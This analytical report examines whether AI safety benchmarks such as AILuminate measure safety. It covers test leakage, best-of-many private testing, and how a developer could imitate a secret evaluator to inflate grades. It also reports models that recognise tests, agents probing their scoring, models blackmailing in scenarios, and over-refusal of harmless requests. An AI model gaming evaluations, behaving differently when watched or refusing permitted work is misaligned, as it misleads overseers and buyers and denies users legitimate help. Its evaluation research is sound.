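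If a large customer considers only chatbots with a recent grade, a developer that withholds its grade loses the contract, regardless of what buyers would have inferred from its silence. Such a requirement solves the problem of buyers not noticing missing grades. A few large buyers or insurers could have more influence over disclosure than thousands of small customers.

Reputation can also work if people see the score at the right moment. After Los Angeles County required restaurants to post hygiene grades in 1998, hospitalizations for food-borne illness fell by 20%, largely because hygiene improved. Dranove and Jin repeat a common view that good reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* helped Japanese carmakers win American customers in the 1970s. A lesser-known AI developer might gain from a good grade in the same way.

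Liability could reward safety even where quality is hard to verify. Grossman points out that a seller can offer a warranty against a failure that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. Similarly, a developer could promise to compensate customers for harm its chatbot causes. If claims were proportional to violating responses, D would pay nine times as much as A for the same amount of use. A could afford to make the promise, and D's refusal to match it would suggest to customers that D's chatbot was less safe.

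But liability can also discourage testing, because a poor score could help a plaintiff show that the developer knew about a problem. Dranove and Jin warn that if drug companies had to disclose every finding about side effects, they might run fewer studies. A law that forced developers to publish every safety score could have the same effect unless it also required them to run the tests.

### Predictions to check

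These explanations overlap, but they predict different things.

- If companies withhold bad scores, those that stay silent should do worse when outsiders test them. The HELM Safety results fit this, though they cover only six developers.
- If buyers' inattention is the main obstacle, developers with good scores should be the first to publish once large customers, insurers or regulators require a score.
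- If free-riding is the main obstacle, a benchmark should struggle for money and staff even when companies use it and consider it valid. It should do better when contributors get something that others don't, such as a result that helps them sell a product.
- If developers shop for testers, less-known companies should seek strict outside tests more often than famous ones, and each developer should quote the tests on which it does best.
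- If broad grades weaken incentives, systems should cluster just inside the better side of a grade boundary. Checking this would require exact violation rates for many systems, not only their grades.

A developer might also withhold its score because it doesn't think the test measures safety. In that case, even developers with excellent scores would see little reason to publish them, and informed buyers wouldn't ask for them. Developers could also withhold scores because buyers are inattentive, so evidence about whether the tests are valid would help distinguish the two explanations.

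## Evidence on test leakage and the cost of secret tests

Test leakage occurs when knowledge of a test reaches a system or its developer and raises the system's safety score without improving its behavior. MLCommons guards against it mainly by keeping AILuminate's official prompts and evaluator secret. Secrecy probably protects the scores, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the test, and those mistakes can do as much damage as leakage.

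### How a test can leak

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways test questions get into a model's training data. Developers may collect the test files from the web, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Fine-tuning data may contain similar questions and answers. Some developers may also add the questions on purpose to get a higher score. Paraphrased and translated questions also count as leaks, so a search for exact copies won't find every leak.

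Accidental exposure is probably less of a problem for safety tests. A mathematics question often appears online next to its answer, so a model can get it right by memorizing the answer. But a request for a scam message has no answer key, and seeing the request in training data does little to make a model refuse it. To raise a safety score, someone usually has to train the model to refuse such prompts.

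The table lists six routes that could affect AILuminate. The last column gives safeguards that MLCommons had not adopted in version 1.0, according to the checklist Ghosh and colleagues published with it.

| Route | AILuminate's main countermeasure | Safeguard not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts get into training data | Suppliers write new prompts, and the hidden set stays secret | Searching the web for the prompts |
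| A developer tunes its system on the practice set | Grades come from the hidden set | Signed agreements not to train on the practice set |
| A developer's servers record the prompts during an official run | Reserve prompts can replace the old ones | Canaries (marked items that reveal whether a model trained on the test) |
| A supplier resells its prompts | Contracts forbid it | Monitoring the web for leaked prompts |
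| A developer imitates the evaluator | The evaluator stays secret | Human judges for every response |
| A developer takes the test many times | MLCommons doesn't offer official tests on demand | A strict limit on the number of tests |

The checklist also records a license that forbids training on the practice set. But the public tenth of that set is under a Creative Commons license (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they give credit. Any ban on training would have to be in the terms for the other nine tenths, which MLCommons provides on request.

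Keeping the hidden set secret gives only partial protection, because it comes from the same pool as the practice set. A chatbot that has learned to refuse the practice prompts will probably refuse many similar hidden ones. This is an improvement if the chatbot also becomes safer with real users, but if it has only learned the suppliers' style, its grade is inflated, and comparing its practice and hidden scores might not reveal the problem.

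The third route is hard to close for commercial models. MLCommons tests some systems through the developer's online service, so the official prompts pass through the developer's servers. A developer that kept them would have the whole hidden set after one run. MLCommons can avoid this by running open-weight models on its own computers.

The reserve prompts could help detect such a leak, since a system trained on the old prompts should do worse on new ones. But violations are so rare that the comparison needs many prompts. Suppose leakage has cut a chatbot's violation rate on the old prompts from 0.6% to 0.3%. It would give about six violating responses to 1,000 new prompts, compared with the three expected from its old score. But a chatbot with a true rate of 0.3% would give six or more by chance about one time in 12. MLCommons would need perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 new prompts to detect a leak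 of this size reliably.

Secrecy matters most for the evaluator. A developer with an exact copy of it could check every draft reply and replace any that the copy flagged. Suppose the evaluator catches 80% of violating responses, and the chatbot would otherwise give 120. The copy would block 96 of them. The official evaluator would miss the other 24 too, so the chatbot would be graded Excellent with no flagged responses, even though 0.2% of its responses were violating. The chatbot would be safer than before, but less safe than its grade suggested.

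The online practice test may weaken this protection, because a developer could collect thousands of the real evaluator's verdicts and train a filter to imitate them. The checklist includes this risk and gives the evaluator's secrecy as the remedy, but secrecy doesn't seem sufficient when developers can see the verdicts.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed evidence of leakage comes from SWE-bench Verified, a capability benchmark of 500 programming problems from public software projects. Automated tests check whether a model's code solves each problem. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites leaked problems and faulty tests as the reasons.

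OpenAI used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for leakage. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to draw out details that a model could only have gotten from training. Another model judged the replies, and a further check on the strongest cases confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the details itself. All three models reproduced the original solution or exact wording of some problems. Gemini produced a problem's description and solution from its identification number alone.

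OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems had leaked, so the study shows that leakage occurred but not how much it raised scores. There are signs that leakage helped GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the problem description, and in its reasoning the model recalled that parameter from the software's release history.

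OpenAI found the faulty tests in a separate audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

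Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model without leaked information would probably score about 84% at most. The best published score was already 80.9%. The faults also increased the advantage from leakage, because a model that had memorized the original solution could pass tests that an equally good new solution would fail.

Leakage didn't stop developers from adopting SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported that it had become a standard metric for releases of leading models, although its test problems came from public code that many developers use for training. So the risk of leakage probably can't explain by itself why developers report so few safety scores. Leakage seems more likely to make a benchmark less useful after developers have adopted it.

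Replacing a worn-out benchmark is also difficult. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder leaks. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

Published measurements of leakage mostly cover capability tests like these. *SDEval* (2025), a method for varying safety tests of models that handle both images and text, cites leakage as a reason to keep changing the tests. There is good reason to expect safety tests to leak, but that doesn't show how much they do. MLCommons is well placed to measure this, at least for memorized prompts, because it could run every graded system on both the practice set and the hidden set and publish the differences.

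### Picking the best of many private tests

A developer can also raise its score without seeing any test questions, by testing several versions of a model in private and publishing only the best result. The main evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a statistical model that accounts for each opponent's strength.

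In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. The site didn't require developers to publish the results of private versions.

The team submitted two identical copies of one model under different names to see how much a developer could gain. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

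LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the findings. It correctly points out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was due to chance. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that publishes only its best result is taking advantage of chance.

The operators have a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the site,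 and the operators were defending their own ranking.

Singh and colleagues also disagreed with LMArena about whether developers could gain by training on data from Chatbot Arena. They trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. That objection is fair, but the same features make the experiment more relevant to AILuminate, which also uses fixed questions and AI judges. Training on material from the same source as a test can evidently raise the score much more than it improves the model in general.

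Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a newly released model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Developers may still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every private result and limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time.

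A similar strategy could change an AILuminate grade. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a chatbot, each with a true violation rate of 0.6%, and the reference system has a rate of 1.0%. Every version deserves a Good. With 12,000 prompts, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.006 × 0.994 ÷ 12,000) ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07 percentage points.

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten scores will be about 1.54 standard errors below the true rate on average:

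0.6% − (1.54 × 0.07%) ≈ 0.49%

This is about 59 violating responses, and the limit for a Very Good grade is 60. A single version would have about an 8% chance of earning Very Good, but the chance that at least one of the ten versions would earn it is nearly 60%.

The independence assumption overstates the developer's gain from choosing the best of ten versions if all ten answer the same hidden prompts. An unusually easy set of prompts would help every version equally, so the developer would gain nothing from it by choosing among them. If half of the variance came from this shared luck, the best version would average about 0.52% and would usually get a Good.

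Testing on the practice set doesn't give a developer the same advantage. If the developer picks the version that did best there by luck, that version's expected rate on the hidden set is still 0.6%. If one version really is safer, MLCommons would want the developer to choose it. The danger comes from repeated official tests, which MLCommons doesn't offer on demand. A strict limit on official tests would become more useful if the Global Assurance Program made them a routine step before each release.

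### When a model recognizes the test

Secret prompts don't prevent evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is probably being tested and may behave differently as a result. Even a prompt the model has never seen may reveal that it is a test, because the wording is unusually tidy or because a stranger asks for something criminal without any earlier conversation. Replacing old prompts with new ones from the same suppliers wouldn't help much, since the style would be much the same.

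In OpenAI's study of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning about one problem that ["Hidden tests will check new behavior."] This is a single transcript, and the model's instructions may have mentioned tests. It shows that the model expected hidden tests, but not that it would have written different code for a real customer.

Recognizing even some of the test prompts could change a chatbot's grade. Suppose a chatbot gives violating responses to 1.0% of harmful requests in ordinary use. If it recognizes half of the test prompts and answers all of those safely, its measured rate falls to 0.5%. With a reference rate of 1.0%, its grade rises from Good to Very Good. Comparison with the reference system wouldn't correct this unless the small models behind the reference recognized tests equally often. Larger models may well recognize tests more often, in which case their grades would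 overstate their safety.

AILuminate may be less exposed to this problem than tests of AI agents. One short prompt gives a model few clues that it is being tested, whereas an agent test may include invented files, accounts and colleagues. Agents can also investigate the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents in a July 2026 security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored.

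MLCommons compared the lengths of its prompts with those in a large collection of real chats, but prompts of realistic length can still look artificial in other ways. MLCommons could test for this by mixing its prompts with real requests and asking models to pick out the test items. It could also place its harmful requests inside ordinary conversations and check whether the violation rate changes. The second experiment would be more informative because a model that recognizes a test may still behave normally.

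### What secrecy costs

OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems, the tests and the original solutions. Nobody outside MLCommons and its contractors can inspect AILuminate's hidden prompts or its evaluator in this way. Secret tests stay usable for longer than public ones, which leak, but their mistakes also last longer because outsiders can't find and correct them.

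*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* describes BenchRisk, a system for scoring benchmarks on problems of this kind. It covers 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 possible safeguards. BenchRisk apparently continues the UL Research Institutes' assessment of AILuminate's reliability, which MLCommons calls the "Benchmarks' Benchmark", or B2. Its failure modes have the same numbers as those in AILuminate's checklist, and the BenchRisk paper's first author, Sean McGregor, was at UL when he co-wrote the AILuminate paper.

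BenchRisk gives each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1 and initially assumes that the failure is certain. Each safeguard reduces the severity or the likelihood. For example, unlimited testing by developers has a severity of 0.8. The reviewers judged that refusing tests on demand cuts its likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points for that safeguard. The final scores run from 0, where the benchmark has reduced none of the known risks, to 100, where it has removed them all.

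| Quality | AILuminate 1.0 | Version 0.5 | ARC-AGI-Private | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity (resists wear and leakage) | 75 | 21 | 52 | 5 |
| Correctness (avoids biased scores) | 77 | 34 | 76 | 70 |
| Comprehensiveness (covers what it claims to) | 51 | 48 | 44 | 42 |
| Consistency (limits random variation) | 81 | 36 | 62 | 36 |
| Intelligibility (users understand the results) | 86 | 66 | 69 | 60 |
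| Mean | 74 | 41 | 61 | 43 |

AILuminate has the highest mean score of the 26 benchmarks. ARC-AGI-Private, the secret version of a set of reasoning puzzles, comes second. Most of the others score very low on longevity, often because academic researchers published the questions so others could repeat the work.

The ranking is useful evidence that MLCommons considered more risks than most benchmark designers do, but weaker evidence that AILuminate's grades are right, because BenchRisk awards points for safeguards without checking the verdicts. It counts the evaluator's secrecy toward AILuminate's correctness score because a developer can't build a secret evaluator into its chatbot, but that secrecy also hides the evaluator's mistakes.

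BenchRisk also relies on what benchmark designers say about their own practices, without requiring proof. The connection between the two projects may have helped AILuminate's score even without favoritism, because people who start from one benchmark's checklist tend to think of the safeguards its designers had already considered.

The scores also involve a good deal of judgement. When five of the authors separately checked another benchmark, BBQ, for the 196 safeguards, all five agreed on 117. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The authors also tried to check whether benchmarks with high longevity scores last longer, but they had suitable data for only seven benchmarks, which they considered far too few to support a conclusion.

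### Checking a test without publishing it

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes private benchmarking, in which the test questions stay confidential and people see only the results. AILuminate mostly follows this approach. Its users still need a way to tell whether the results are sound, and MLCommons could provide one without revealing the current prompts.

MLCommons could let an independent auditor see everything under a confidentiality agreement. The work might be manageable. If each of the 15 systems on the English list had about 100 flagged responses, the auditor could have people review all 1,500, slightly more than the 1,320 replies that annotators checked for version 0.5. This would give the evaluator's false-alarm rate for each system. The auditor would also need to sample the responses that passed, to estimate how many violations the evaluator missed. Publishing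 those figures would reveal almost nothing about the prompts to developers, but buyers would still have to trust the auditor.

Another option is to replace the hidden prompts regularly and publish the old ones. Outsiders could then judge whether the prompts were realistic and whether the evaluator had assessed the replies correctly. Their findings would come late, but many faults in the old prompts would probably also affect the new ones. MLCommons owns the prompts and has reserved the right to release them under a public license, so its contracts with suppliers shouldn't prevent this.

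The main obstacle to replacing the prompts is probably cost, since MLCommons would have to buy another 12,000 for each language every time. It would also have to retest the reference system to tell whether a chatbot's score had changed only because the new prompts were harder. Publishing the old prompts would give developers more material to train on, so the new ones would need to differ in style as well as wording.

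Releasing a retired evaluator would let outsiders measure its error rates directly, but it would be riskier, because developers could use it to predict its successor's verdicts if the two shared some models. MLCommons could instead publish the old replies with the evaluator's verdicts and the human labels. Outsiders could then calculate the error rates without developers getting a working copy, although a determined developer could still train an imitation on the verdicts.

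## Studies of whether safety scores measure safety

Even if an auditor confirmed every verdict of AILuminate's evaluator, the grade could be a poor measure of safety. The prompts might miss the situations in which chatbots do harm, or chatbots might score well for some other reason, such as being overly cautious.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test qualities such as personality that, like safety, nobody can observe directly.

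To judge whether a test measures a quality, researchers check whether its tasks cover all the important aspects of that quality (content validity). Its scores should also agree with those from other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and not simply follow scores on tests of a different one (discriminant validity). For example, if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

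*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well benchmark designers check that their scores measure what they are meant to. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, selected by keyword and with an AI model from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences.

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested terms.
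- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 27.0% relied at least partly on whatever material was easy to get.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

The review stops at 2024 and leaves out AILuminate. AILuminate would do well by its criteria on definitions, since every hazard has a written one, but badly on real-world tasks, since contractors invented the prompts. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat subjective, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52) when a second person reviewed 46 of the papers.

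Most of the 445 benchmarks measure capabilities, and only 8.1% concern alignment. Developers readily report scores on capability benchmarks with these weaknesses, so doubtful validity alone can't explain why they report so few safety scores.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. AILuminate fits this pattern, counting tax advice without a disclaimer and instructions for making nerve gas as one violating response each. MLCommons did publish a statement of what its test leaves out, which only about a third of the 210 benchmarks had.

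Pass/fail rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The paper applies its formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a collection of real chats, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. The formula therefore gives about 11 unrefused requests per million queries for self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content. The paper's table implies 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula. The 11 self-harm requests may still matter more than the 9,000 for sexual content, so a buyer would also need to weigh severity.

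### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested many safety benchmarks for discriminant validity, meaning whether they measure something distinct from general capability. They worried that a developer could raise a safety score simply by building a more capable model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

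1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put all the scores on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its value on that combination, which captured about 71% of the variation between models.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings:

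ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. This version of the formula assumes no ties. ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the other reversed. Suppose two lists rank five models identically, except that the third and fourth swap places. Then Σd² is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

The table gives some of the results for chat models. On every benchmark, a higher score is meant to be safer.

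| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 |
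| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues treated correlations with capability below 0.40 as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The cutoff is imprecise because, with 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. A measured 0.80 is compatible with about 0.6 to 0.9, so the finding is fairly secure for the benchmarks with the highest correlations.

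When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a developer can't cite a better score as evidence of special work on safety. The benchmark may still be valid, because more capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods. Capability also largely determines the score when the correlation is strongly negative, as with WMDP, but more capable models then score worse.

The study predates AILuminate. Its most similar tests are the three that used jailbreaks to elicit harmful answers, and their correlations with capability ranged from −0.28 to −0.43. AILuminate's public grades also suggest that it doesn't mainly measure capability, since Google's small Gemma 2 9b earned Very Good and OpenAI's far more capable GPT-4o earned Good.

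The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, but later studies of AI agents have found the same problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. Overall accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records labeled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether the same answers appear to measure capability can therefore depend on how the tester scores them.

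R-Judge's main metric, F1, has a worse problem. It combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe scores

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69 without reading any of them. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

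A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, the safest on AgentHarm was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that came last at recognizing harmless records in R-Judge and second to last at resisting prompt injection. In an MLCommons pilot test with images, some open models also appeared "safe by accident", as Ghosh and colleagues put it, because they had misunderstood the request.

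Testers can reduce the correlation between safety scores and general capability by choosing a different metric. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of eight agents that operate phones, one safety measure correlated with general capability at 0.91 and another at only 0.24.

Estimating any of these correlations reliably takes more models than most studies have. Wang and colleagues at first found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A study of AILuminate's validity using the 15 systems on its English list could easily produce a similarly misleading result.

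### When nearly every model scores well

A valid safety test can still stop being useful for comparing models if most of them get similar scores. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and suggests that current benchmarks may be too coarse to distinguish between the leading models.

Small differences between the top scores are often due to chance. Suppose two models would pass 97% and 98% of all possible prompts, and a tester gives each of them 500. They would fail about 15 and 10 prompts, and the worse model would score higher more than one time in ten. A ranking of 20 models this close together would contain many such errors.

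HELM Safety averages five tests, and most of the crowding in its scores seems to come from four of them. In the scores that the Future of Life Institute compiled, xAI's model averaged 0.84 overall but only 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests refusal of harmful requests. If the five tests count equally, xAI averaged 0.95 on the other four, and the other five developers averaged 0.97 or 0.98. OpenAI and xAI differ by 0.58 on HarmBench but by only 0.14 overall, because the other four tests are nearly saturated. Buyers would learn more from the HarmBench scores than from the overall ranking.

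AILuminate's moving reference system gives it only limited protection from saturation. If the reference system's violation rate fell to 0.2%, the thresholds for Very Good and Excellent would both be 0.1%, so the Very Good grade would disappear.

### Harmless requests that a chatbot refuses

AILuminate doesn't penalize needless refusals, so a chatbot that refused everything could get a good grade unless MLCommons excluded it for breaking the rules. HELM Safety partly addresses this problem by including XSTest, which tests the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Scale AI's FORTRESS goes further by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, it might pair a request for a plan to repeat a famous crime with a request for a history of that crime. Its prompts cover weapons of mass destruction, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial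 activities.

Experts wrote four to seven yes/no questions for each harmful prompt about whether the reply contains information that would help someone carry out the harm. Three AI models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. A separate model checks how many of 500 harmless prompts the chatbot refused. Lower is better on both measures.

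| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused | AILuminate grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% | Very Good |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% | None found |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.1 | 5.2% | None found |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% | Very Good |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 1.7% | Good |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% | None found |

The two Claude models with Very Good grades from AILuminate refused more harmless prompts than any of the other 24 models in Scale AI's table. GPT-4o, which had a lower grade, refused very few. Three models are too few to show a pattern, and the two testers may have used different versions of them. But this is what one would expect if AILuminate rewards caution and does not penalize models for refusing harmless prompts. A buyer who saw only the AILuminate grades would not know that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about one in five legitimate requests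 on sensitive topics.

The newer Claude 4 Sonnet, which reasons before it answers, had nearly as low a risk score but refused only a quarter as many harmless prompts. So developers can reduce needless refusals without giving up much safety, and they would get credit for it if a test reported both numbers.

FORTRESS also has weaknesses. Its judges are o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also among the models it ranks, and o3 places near the top. The harmless prompts are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, so the refusal rates would greatly overestimate how often models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use.

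### Single replies, American norms and agents

MLCommons leaves bias out of AILuminate because detecting it takes a longer context or repeated interactions. The test would also miss a chatbot that handles one message about self-harm well but gradually comes to agree with a desperate user over an hour of conversation.

MLCommons commissioned a Stanford psychiatry group to review replies about suicide and self-harm, because experts may recognize unacceptable answers that an average annotator would miss. Ghosh and colleagues say a future version of the benchmark may use the group's categories.

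The guidelines' reliance on American norms also limits the grade's validity. The hate guidelines, for example, allow a reply that demeans people for their political affiliation. People in a country with a recent history of political violence might consider such a reply dangerous, and there the grade would measure compliance with the guidelines rather than safety.

The largest gap concerns agents, because AILuminate evaluates a system's written responses, not its actions. One category covers hacking, but it tests only whether a chatbot assists users who ask for help with it. The test couldn't detect an agent that breaks into a system without being asked to while working on an assigned task, so it doesn't cover the July 2026 incident that METR investigated.

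A chatbot's refusals may still indicate how it would act as an agent. Wang and colleagues found that models that resisted jailbreaks in text also tended to complete less of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with a wide plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97.

But both of those tests involve a user who asks for harm. The team also gave models fictional scenarios in which they could choose to blackmail someone or leak information. Models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse in these scenarios (a correlation of −0.44), though they did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (0.60). A developer can't assume that making a model more capable will also improve this kind of behavior.

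### Safety under deliberate attack

AILuminate's main test excludes expert attackers, and the draft jailbreak benchmark shows how much that matters. MLCommons tested each model under normal conditions and again under attack, with the same hazard categories and the same kind of grading. Stanford HAI reports that most models scored Good or Very Good at first, and that nearly every score dropped under attack, some by a full grade or more. (Its list of highlights says that all of them dropped, as MLCommons did in its announcement.)

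The draft covers mainly open-weight models, so the result may not hold for commercial systems with extra filters. It is still good evidence that a grade based on ordinary use overstates how safe a model is against a determined attacker.

MLCommons defines resilience by how far a system's performance falls under attack, but the size of that drop can mislead. Suppose attacks raise one model's violation rate from 0.5% to 5% and another's from 10% to 12%. The second model's rate rises less, but under attack it gives more than twice as many violating responses as the first. For buyers worried about attackers, the score under attack therefore matters more than the size of the drop.

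A fixed set of attacks probably also understates the danger. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI systems, in which attacks adapted to the model's responses. The attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Techniques that worked on one model often worked less well on others, so a test that uses the same attacks on every model may favor models on which those attacks work poorly.

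### What MLCommons claims for a grade

MLCommons doesn't claim that a good grade means a system is safe. Ghosh and colleagues call AILuminate a useful indicator with substantial limitations and write that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety." They also say they didn't develop the list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm. These caveats are a fair answer to critics who object that the benchmark doesn't cover agents or long conversations.

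This answer is less convincing for needless refusals, which occur within the single replies that AILuminate does test. The disclaimers also conflict somewhat with the purpose of the overall grade, which Ghosh and colleagues designed to help nontechnical people with yes-or-no questions such as "Should I buy this system?"

Whether a grade is valid depends on what someone uses it for. A bank choosing a chatbot for its website could reasonably use AILuminate to rule out any graded Poor. If the bank later let its chatbot move customers' money, it could learn almost nothing about the new risk from the grade.

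## Two ratings that did become standards: MLPerf and crash tests

Chip makers enter MLPerf, the speed benchmark that MLCommons also runs, because a good result helps them sell hardware. Carmakers have less choice about crash ratings, because a testing program can buy a car and publish the result even if the maker objects. AILuminate doesn't offer chatbot developers a similar sales benefit, and MLCommons has only a limited ability to test their products and publish results without their agreement. These differences probably explain more of AILuminate's slow uptake than any flaw in how it grades chatbots.

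MLCommons has made the comparison with cars itself. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* reports that at AILuminate's launch, MLCommons president Peter Mattson pointed to the car and aviation industries, where rigorous measurement had helped bring about the low risk people now take for granted.

### How MLPerf times a system

MLPerf Training measures how long a computer system takes to train an AI model, and MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained one. In MLPerf Training, the clock starts when the system first accesses the data and stops when the model reaches a fixed quality target (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019, *MLPerf Training Benchmark*). In one of the original tasks, the model had to label 74.9% of test images correctly.

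Without a quality target, a system could score well by processing data quickly and learning little from it. For example, a large system runs most efficiently when it handles many images at once. The model in this task reached its target after about 64 passes through the data with batches of about 4,000 images, but it could need more than 80 passes, or about 30% more computation, with batches of about 16,000. A system that used the larger batches would have to process images about 30% faster to finish at the same time.

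Training time also varies by chance, so a single run is not a reliable measure. Submitters run each image task five times and the other tasks ten times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. Five runs of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 30 minutes would give a result of 22 minutes. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining variation at very roughly ±2.5% for image tasks and ±5% for the others.

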